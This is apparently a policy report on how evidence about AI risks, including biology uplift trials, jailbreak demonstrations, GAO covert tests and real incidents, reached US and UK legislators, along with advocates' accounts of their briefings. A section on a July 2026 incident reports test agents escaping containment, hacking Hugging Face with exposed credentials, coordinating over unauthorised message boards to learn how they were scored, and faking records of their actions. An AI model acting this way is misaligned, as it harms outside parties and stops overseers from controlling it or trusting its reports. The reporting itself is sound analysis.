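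In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, published by RAND, two RAND researchers and three from Johns Hopkins University called AI for biology unpredictable and potentially dangerous. They urged governments to work out faster which risks deserve most attention and what testing would be adequate. Their concern is compatible with the null result, which covered only chatbots that help with planning.

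At least one person who had spread the earlier warnings also publicised the null result. In *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that they had probably shared the earlier claims in a newsletter and in private conversations, so it seemed important to draw attention to a negative finding. A briefer who has passed on a claim to a legislative office could likewise report a later negative finding in a two-line email.

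### Laboratory and computer trials in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI based its concerns about its models' biological capability largely on tests of the models themselves. Lentzos and colleagues had argued that the real barrier to making biological weapons was practical skill, which such tests can't measure.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Staff who assessed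 the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded in either group for this result to prove that AI doesn't help. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, which could easily have happened by chance, there would have been six successes to three, and AI would have appeared to double the success rate. Success was 0.79 times as common with AI as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If five in 76 is the normal rate without AI, that range corresponds to between one and 13 successes among the 77 people who had AI.

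The researchers worked out how likely the trial was to detect a real effect, given how few people finished. If AI raised the expected number of successes in the group from five to nine or ten, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, or roughly 14 people and 31. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) had guessed 12% without AI and 27% with it. These forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed and predicted a large benefit from AI that did not appear in the main result. Campaigners and sceptics both rely on expert forecasts about AI and biology, and this is one of the few that anyone has been able to check.

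Other results from the trial are slight evidence that AI helped. Of the 77 people with AI, 53 succeeded at growing cells, compared with 42 of the 76 without it. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but met it when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

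Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, so they are easy to confuse. The 1.4 refers to a single typical task, while the comparison of four people with five refers to the whole sequence.

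A briefer could accurately say that AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with individual laboratory tasks, and that the trial found no clear effect on finishing the sequence. Quoting only the 1.4, or only the four and the five, would be misleading.

Participants who had AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the argument that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so they may have got less help from AI than they could have.

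The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. But they couldn't work on the problem at home or ask another person for help, and a real attacker might have more time or training. Hong and colleagues say the results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case, particularly since newer tools for biologists make fewer errors. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which had a representative on the board that approved publication. The researchers had publicly registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder for anyone to reshape the results afterwards.

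*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study from the same month, makes AI look much more powerful. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biology questions and coding problems than novices with only the internet. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of scores exaggerates the difference. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. AI made no clear difference on one test, which required long answers about virology.

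The two studies don't conflict. AI clearly helped novices answer difficult questions on a screen, but it is unclear whether it helped them finish difficult laboratory work. Someone who cites a model's exam results as evidence that it can help a terrorist is assuming that help with answering questions carries over to laboratory work.

Amodei's forecast has held up moderately well in its weaker form and badly in its stronger one. The laboratory trial began just under two years after he testified, at the start of the "two to three years" he had named, and it used models without their safety filters. Those models did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices, since 73 of 77 failed to complete even a simplified sequence in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. But the trial can't show what models could do by the end of that period, in mid-2026, or how much AI would help someone who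 already had some training.

### DNA synthesis screening

The main request to Congress in 2026 was narrower than the broad regulation Amodei had recommended in 2023. Biologists often order custom DNA or RNA from companies. Some of these companies check what customers order and who they are, but the law doesn't require them to. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI, along with dozens of scientists and security experts, asked Congress in a public letter to make this screening mandatory and to require companies to keep records of their orders (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, Fortune).

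On AI, the signatories wrote only of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Fortune reported in its headline that the executives were warning Congress that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons. As in 2023, a possibility about the future had become a claim about the present, but this time the people who gave the warning weren't responsible.

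In February, Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had already introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless material. Klobuchar had attended Amodei's hearing in 2023, but she told the witnesses that her particular interest was elections, so her attendance is weak evidence that his testimony led to her bill.

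The case for mandatory screening doesn't depend on proof that AI provides uplift, so a legislator who thinks AI adds nothing could still vote for it. A company that sells dangerous genetic material to the wrong customer creates a risk whether that customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctoral supervisor. Uplift does affect how much good the rule would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a long period 10 attackers would succeed without AI and 14 with it, and that screening would stop half of them. The rule would prevent five attacks without AI and seven with it.

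The laboratory trial offers Congress little evidence for or against the proposed rule about who may buy the materials, because the researchers supplied them to the participants.

The proposal faces other objections. Lentzos and colleagues consider the skill to handle pathogens a bigger barrier than obtaining material, and if they are right, screening addresses the easier step. Screening also wouldn't stop an attacker who already has access to a pathogen. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from a microbiologist who had worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and a person in that position may not need to order anything. AI executives also have an incentive to recommend a law that puts most of the burden on a different industry. Some DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the letter too, which weakens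 that objection, but companies that already screen would gain from a rule that bound their competitors.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, helped organise the letter. Its executive director, Zach Graves, had told Politico in 2023 that effective altruists put too much weight on very unlikely existential risks, though its economist Samuel Hammond defended the movement in the same article. Someone who rejects arguments about extinction can still support a screening rule, and an aide can explain the rule to her boss without relying on a forecast about AI.

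### The cost of overstatement

Advocates often tell one another that an exaggerated claim will ruin their credibility. The evidence for this from the bioweapons episode is indirect, and does not include an aide saying that she stopped trusting someone after a claim did not hold up.

The closest thing to a recorded penalty for exaggeration is the House science committee's criticism of RAND's first report. But RAND presented that report as preliminary, so it's an odd example of exaggeration being punished, and the members complained while RAND was being considered for public funding. RAND's reputation seems to have recovered quickly with at least one sceptical organisation, ITIF, which relied on its next study.

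In late 2023, an advocate urged Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who is influential on AI, to restrict open models because they could give dangerous capabilities to bad actors. Lieu then told Politico that people in the tech industry who talk about existential threats believe what they say, but that he wasn't sure AI posed dangers on that scale. He also asked why so few of them wanted him to regulate facial recognition. He objected to what the advocates left out and did not accuse them of making a false claim.

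Some evidence suggests that alarming claims persuade policymakers. One of the anonymous researchers in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* thought that policymakers were coming to accept existential risk because they heard about it so often. After hearing experts disagree about catastrophic risk, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said, "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk." Amodei has not obviously lost credibility, and Lord Hunt cited his warnings in the House of Lords in 2026.

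Still, the head of a leading AI company will get meetings whether or not his forecasts come true, while a newcomer whose forecasts fail may not. An office that loses confidence in a visitor has no reason to announce it and can just stop answering her emails, so outsiders would rarely see the penalty even if it were common. Congressional staff told Kirshenbaum that they discount most claims of crisis, which suggests that each exaggeration may also make them less likely to believe the next visitor.

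It's therefore uncertain how often individual advocates lose credibility by overstating. Accuracy matters either way, because a legislator who believes an exaggerated claim may choose the wrong policy. In this episode, people could have made an accurate version of each claim at the time, and most of the accurate versions were hardly longer than what they said.

| Claim | Evidence at the time | Overstated? | What could accurately have been said |
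|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in writing, 2023: without guardrails, there is a substantial risk that AI will supply all the missing knowledge in two to three years | An unpublished six-month study and trends in computing | Partly. The warning had hedges, but the extrapolation was not "straightforward" | "Today's models give some specialised help, unreliably. They may improve a great deal in two to three years, but we can't say how much." |
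| Amodei's spoken version and Blumenthal's summary, 2023 | The same | Yes. Amodei dropped the condition, and Blumenthal shortened the timescale | "There may be a serious risk in two to three years if developers don't add safeguards." |
| Soice and colleagues, 2023: chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | One hour of answers in a class, with no comparison group | Yes | "Chatbots gave students worrying information. We don't know whether it adds to a search engine or would work in a laboratory." |
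| RAND's first report, 2023: models can produce guidance useful for planning an attack | Early conversations with models | No, though it was easy to misread | "The models produce worrying text, and we haven't tested whether it would help an attacker." |
| ITIF: language models don't significantly add to anyone's ability to carry out an attack | Small studies of 2023 models and a commission's judgement | Yes, in the opposite direction | "Early studies found little or no help from 2023 models. They were too small to rule out a moderate effect and can't speak for later models." |
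| Open letter to Congress, 2026: there is a real possibility that knowledge barriers will erode | A laboratory trial with no clear effect on completion, and large gains on computer-based tasks | No | The letter's own wording, perhaps adding, "Screening is worthwhile even if AI turns out to add little." |

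## Demonstrations and real incidents as evidence

Hong and colleagues needed a summer in a laboratory to produce results that are hard to sum up in a sentence. An AI demonstration takes a few minutes, and an aide can follow it without any statistics and describe it to her boss the same afternoon. Watching a system act may therefore persuade someone who would ignore a report, though none of the field experiments on legislative offices tested this. During 2025 and 2026, several organisations showed AI systems to officials in Washington. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer) attacked a real company.

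### Private demonstrations in Washington

CivAI, a nonprofit that builds demonstrations of AI misuse, has an app in which well-known AI models appear to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons. The group has given about two dozen private showings to the offices of lawmakers, national security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. CivAI co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara said senior staff in one congressional office were shocked. An AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this behaviour.

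A single example can disprove a claim that something never happens, so if the lobbyists had said that guardrails always work, the staff were right to trust them less. But the app used older models with their safeguards removed. Companies have since made newer models harder to trick, and the lobbyists may have been describing those. The story also comes from the people who gave the demonstration, who have reason to remember their most successful meeting.

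CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible" because users can interact with it. Users can confirm that a model produced some text, but most, including the TIME reporter who saw the app, cannot tell whether the text is correct. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", while Google said it could not verify this without reviewing the research. By Anthropic's own measure, the Claude model in the app was below the company's threshold for danger. These statements are compatible, since a novice can have mostly correct instructions and still fail in the laboratory.

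Demonstrations are better evidence when the audience can judge the result. CivAI showed state legislative staff in Sacramento how AI can help criminals commit fraud, an event described as a "wake-up call" in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. An aide can judge for herself whether a fake message would have fooled her, but not whether a recipe for a virus would work.

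On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security terrorism research centre invited all House members to a closed session where they could interact with AI models that had no safeguards. The organisers concealed the models' names, Nickel (2026) reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb.

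Letting members of Congress ask their own questions was a good idea because it reduces the suspicion that the presenters picked a few lucky examples. But it doesn't help members judge accuracy, since few of them could tell a workable answer about nuclear weapons from a useless one. Even with a workable answer, the hardest part of building such a weapon is getting the material.

The research centre had also asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with safeguards refused and the one without them complied. This was a proper comparison, but it measured the effect of the safeguards rather than how much risk a model adds beyond an internet search.

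Members came out alarmed. August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said that "guardrails need to be attached", while Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Garbarino, Evans, Pfluger and Ogles are all Republicans, which is notable because most Republican state legislators surveyed by Jacobson and colleagues preferred looser oversight of AI. However, Pfluger spoke of working with industry, and a law requiring companies to add guardrails might do little about models whose guardrails someone had already removed.

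Anthropic executives later gave the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). An aide who attended said it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies so that they could fix software flaws before adversaries exploited them (CyberScoop). This demonstration led to a call for wider use, whereas the earlier one had led to calls for guardrails. Some of the difference may be due to who presented, since the first group studies terrorists and Anthropic sells the model it demonstrated.

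### Checks that would strengthen a demonstration

The most careful demonstration so far came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Each of the four produced information for a terrorist attack in under 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid. GAO published the results that autumn in *Artificial Intelligence* and judged the plans feasible.

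The tests don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with ordinary skills and count every failed attempt. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one of the companies reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and said that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and others got replies that steered towards something safer. The investigators persisted and got what they wanted from all four platforms. Even if those four tests were a random sample of attempts by equally skilled people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

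Specialists can check whether the output is accurate, preferably without knowing which texts came from an AI model. GAO consulted experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. Its investigators also visited sites and found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. But the investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so some of the plans' quality may have been due to their work. OpenAI asked them to clarify where the details had come from.

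Anthropic objected that the investigators had no baseline without AI, so they could not measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that the details "were not novel", but said that AI had cut work that could have taken weeks or months to hours. This is plausible, but no one tested it by timing a second team that used a search engine instead of AI.

The RAND study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did include the comparison. Half of the participants had AI tools and half did not, and the study found mostly insignificant benefits for completing a whole attack. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are older than Mythos, so the result can't be used to dismiss what the committee saw.

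Evidence of whether anyone would use the output comes from police records and company logs. Nickel reported that the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT beforehand. If so, at least one attacker has consulted a chatbot, though investigators would still have to determine whether its answers helped him.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the covert tests, said they made it clear that the threat "is no longer theoretical". She was right about the safeguards, which a determined person could get past on all four platforms in spring 2026. That is a good reason for Congress to ask companies how they test them. The tests don't show, as she predicted, that a major AI-assisted attack is a question of "when — not if". The findings may also soon be out of date. All four companies said they had since improved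 their products, and OpenAI said a newer model had refused the prompts behind the three worst responses it found, though nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack was a real incident rather than a staged demonstration. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said that a research model it had not intended to release was mainly responsible. It later added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services.

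Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR said it took no payment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports METR's findings. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked some records of their actions, though only on a small scale.

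METR mostly examined one week, 7 to 13 July. It noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but it did not determine when OpenAI found out. The date is important for judging whether the company was careless or taken by surprise.

One could reasonably argue that this was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the company had asked for hacking and then failed to contain it. The exposed credentials were also a familiar kind of mistake. A security engineer might respond with better isolation and stricter passwords, without needing any theory about what AI systems want.

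Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident when it tested OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. But according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. The institute did not know whether the models had treated the situation as real or as a fictional test. OpenAI said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

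However, poor containment doesn't explain why agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, or why some of them faked records. The Hugging Face attack is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can exceed their authorised scope, and can coordinate and conceal some of their actions while doing so. It is weaker evidence about the products companies sell, because the main model was unreleased and the test encouraged hacking.

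Irreversible loss of control is a much larger claim. OpenAI investigated the attack, published a report and let outsiders examine the records, so people could still respond. The argument about superintelligence also depends on systems far more capable than these. The attack supports one part of that argument, that a system may pursue a goal in ways its developer never intended, but it provides little evidence about when anyone will build a superintelligent system or whether people could stop it.

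How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. For example, a hypothetical legislator might put the chance of irreversible loss of control at 2% and think an early incident like this one is 90% likely if the danger is real (all figures here are made up). If she thinks such an incident is 45% likely even when the danger isn't real, seeing one should raise her estimate to only about 4%. If she thinks it is only 9% likely in that case, her estimate should rise to about 17%. People who were confident that AI agents would never do this have the most reason to reconsider.

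In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the entire human species. They argued that such forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The July attack should make them less sure that the forecasts overestimate AI's ability to hack. It hardly affects their argument about real-world complexity, because the agents attacked computer systems, and a threat to everyone's survival would also have to work in the physical world.

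### The response in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu cited the attack and said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). His position may have shifted since 2023, when he was not sure that AI posed existential dangers. But he spoke of "catastrophic harm" rather than extinction, and he and Moran had probably been working on the bill before they heard about the Hugging Face attack.

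In August, Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing, MLex reported in *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the most advanced AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

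The most detailed inquiry came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records of how it had handled the agents. He wrote of "evidence that OpenAI knew" about their behaviour and let the tests continue, though METR had not established this. He acknowledged the limits of METR's review and complained that its researchers could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

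*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley also used warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. OpenAI's records could show when its staff noticed the problem and what they did next, but the inquiry can't determine whether those warnings are right.

According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, lawmakers that week appeared to be responding both to the attack and to Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had just announced that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly.

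*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had sent congressional leaders a letter urging a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. The senators wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of AI agents "to wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". This claim is about hacking, and the evidence supports it fairly well. The doubts were probably not Blumenthal's own, because he had been warning about AI since at least 2023.

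The aide at the Mythos demonstration spoke of reinforced urgency. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, similarly argues that the incidents "remind us that the time to act is now". None of these people described rejecting the warnings before an incident and accepting them afterwards. The incidents seem to have given people who were already worried a reason to act sooner and an example to cite.

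They did not persuade everyone. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Solender. But in June he had ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release, which is consistent with dismissing warnings of a takeover while still worrying about hacking.

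By December there were several proposals, and some of them might not have applied to the attack that helped inspire them.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies must be able to shut down their systems and must report incidents | Doubtful. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others |
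| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler), introduced on 10 November | The National Security Agency reviews powerful models before release | Probably not, because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model |
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan proposes to revise it | More incident reporting, plus audits and disclosure when AI helps to build new AI | Unclear until she publishes the text |
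| Superintelligence ban (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A permanent ban, and a pause in advanced AI development until a regulator sets safety rules | Possibly, if the pause had already been in force |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) is the source for the gap in the Kill Switch Act, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* is the source for the terms of the second bill. An aide who wanted to prevent a repeat of the July attack could start by asking whether a bill covers models that a company uses only internally.

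The November elections make it harder to attribute what happened next to the incidents. Democrats won both chambers, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings in 2027 to AI risk.

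House members from both parties have also set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Such a group could quickly tell an office whether an alarming story is true, though it will still depend on companies for the logs.

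## What people who briefed lawmakers on AI risk report

Well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a handful of advocates were visiting legislative offices to warn about dangers from advanced AI. Akash Wasil, Leticia García Martínez and Jason Green-Lowe have each published a detailed account of their meetings. These accounts are like medical case reports, which describe what happened to particular patients. They can show that something is possible, such as an MP signing a statement about human extinction, but not how often other MPs would sign or why this one did, because they include no comparison group of similar lawmakers who weren't briefed.

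### Wasil's meetings in Washington

In May and June 2023, Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus (Wasil's online name) and hath, describes the trip in detail. Wasil worked for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the trip was his own idea. He had little political experience, so he first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Hardly any of them had ever talked to congressional staff, and one prominent figure told him not to go. He then sent a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy, and a surprising number replied.

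Wasil told them that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He cited the extinction statement once it was public, and outlined some ideas for regulation that he was preparing for NTIA, including a licensing scheme. He rarely made loss of control his main point, and listed it with threats that sounded less speculative, such as deliberate misuse.

Wasil had expected staff to dismiss extinction risk as science fiction. Most had no firm opinion and were grateful for the chance to ask basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some were already worried, and glad that somebody else was working on the problem. Few planned to do anything themselves, though about 10% of offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Wasil met only about four staff (6% to 8% of his meetings) who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well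 placed to help advance a bill. He thinks finding them was probably the main benefit of the trip.

Many staff asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. Aides may ask this because they are eager to act, but it is also a quick way to find out whether a visitor has thought a proposal through.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May, partway through Wasil's trip. He does not compare the meetings in which he cited it with the earlier ones. That comparison would have been a rough test of whether famous signatures persuade staff. Wasil, who had helped to draft the statement, was struck by how much it mattered in general.

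Wasil later said that he would emphasise loss of control and superintelligence more if he did the briefings again. Reviewing his own account, he wrote that officials now accepted that AI matters for national security, so briefers should spend their time on specific threats, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. He also came to favour explaining directly that AI progress could suddenly speed up if AI systems took over AI research, and thought there was more interest in hearing this than in 2023. Wasil had sat through dozens of meetings, but he didn't try the more direct message on that trip, so he can't say how the same staff would have responded.

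### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez first wrote about her work for ControlAI in May 2025, after briefing more than 70 parliamentarians and holding eight meetings with staff alone. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers her work up to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample and peers 35%, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her evidence is therefore mostly about legislators, unlike Wasil's, which is almost entirely about staff.

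Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians in García Martínez's first report were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous.

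García Martínez relies heavily on other people's authority. If she simply says that AI could cause human extinction, her listener asks how, and she has to prove it without any standing of her own. So she hands over the 2023 statement and explains who some of the signatories are. Parliamentarians read down the list, and some remark on a name they recognise, such as Bill Gates. She waits until then to explain why the signatories are worried.

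Some of her listeners object that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to attract investors. She replies that scientists without that incentive have signed too, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but a list of signatories doesn't show how many experts would have refused to sign. Gates's name may also impress a politician more than it should, since he is not an authority on AI safety.

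She also brings polls and press cuttings, and parliamentarians usually ask to keep the cuttings. A survey by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov found that 79% of people supported a UK regulator for AI, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The polls and cuttings are evidence that voters might care, which fits what congressional staff say about the influence of constituents, but they don't show that the danger is real. The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because few people would tell a pollster that companies should release products without showing they are safe.

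She also argues that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe, just as engineers must show that a bridge will bear its load and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. This argument doesn't require proof of danger, and it reverses the burden of proof that NTIA chose for open models. But engineers know how to test a bridge, whereas Lofgren found in 2024 that standard tests for AI were missing. Without such tests, a law requiring proof of safety might amount to a ban.

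At the end of a briefing, García Martínez asked the lawmaker to support a three-paragraph statement. When ControlAI first showed it to some MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and growth sped up.

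The staff were wrong about what politicians will say in public, a subject they should know well. However, signatories commit to less than García Martínez's summary suggests. The word "extinction" appears in a sentence about what scientists and company heads have said, which is true whether or not they are right. Signatories themselves say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", a strong claim with no hedge, and that the government should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Labour MPs could easily agree to the second, because their own party had made the promise.

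### Green-Lowe's reports and the meetings that failed

Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who posts online as Mass_Driver, ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. He reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, far more than Wasil or García Martínez. CAIP openly told staff that it worried about catastrophic risks and asked them to consider a model bill. Under the bill, private auditors would check the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate.

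Like the others, he was surprised by how little offices knew. In passages García Martínez quotes, he says at least five offices, some on the Judiciary Committee, did not realise that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers' employees. A member of the House didn't know that engineers can't simply read how a language model works. The director of a district office wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

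Green-Lowe's main evidence of influence is that three offices accepted CAIP's changes to bills they were drafting. He didn't name them, because that would break Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of those bills passed. Three changes in 406 meetings is about one in every 135, though one good amendment to a bill that became law could justify many meetings.

He is also unusually frank about what went badly. When CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staff tended to stare blankly and soon ended the meeting. When CAIP talked about mandatory audits instead, staff were respectful and invited it back, sometimes to meet more senior colleagues. Another person, who tried AI advocacy in Washington in 2018, commented on Wasil's account that they had done badly because they lacked social skills. But people whose meetings fail seldom write about them, so the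 published record probably makes briefing lawmakers look easier than it is.

Green-Lowe wrote much of his account while he was asking for donations to keep CAIP open, which gave him a reason to present its work favourably. When someone complained that CAIP's achievements were hard to verify, he said he would gladly have taken any doubtful donor to a meeting or an event. A donor who went could have confirmed that staff turned up and listened, but not that they did anything differently afterwards. After CAIP closed, one of his former colleagues wrote more cautiously that nobody really knew how much impact it had had.

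| Briefer and setting | Meetings | Message | Ask | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, US Congress, May–June 2023 | 50–70, with staff | Global security risks, with loss of control as one item on a list | Feedback on ideas for regulation | About 10% of offices keen to lead on AI, and about four strong allies |
| García Martínez, UK legislatures, September 2024–February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians | Extinction risk from superintelligence, on the authority of scientists and company heads | Support for a statement that calls for binding regulation | More than 100 supporters |
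| Green-Lowe, US Congress, 2023–2025 | 406, with congressional offices | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI | Mandatory audits | Changes to three draft bills, none of which passed |

### Whether to lead with extinction

Advocates disagree about whether to open with human extinction or with dangers that are nearer and better evidenced, such as hacking and fraud.

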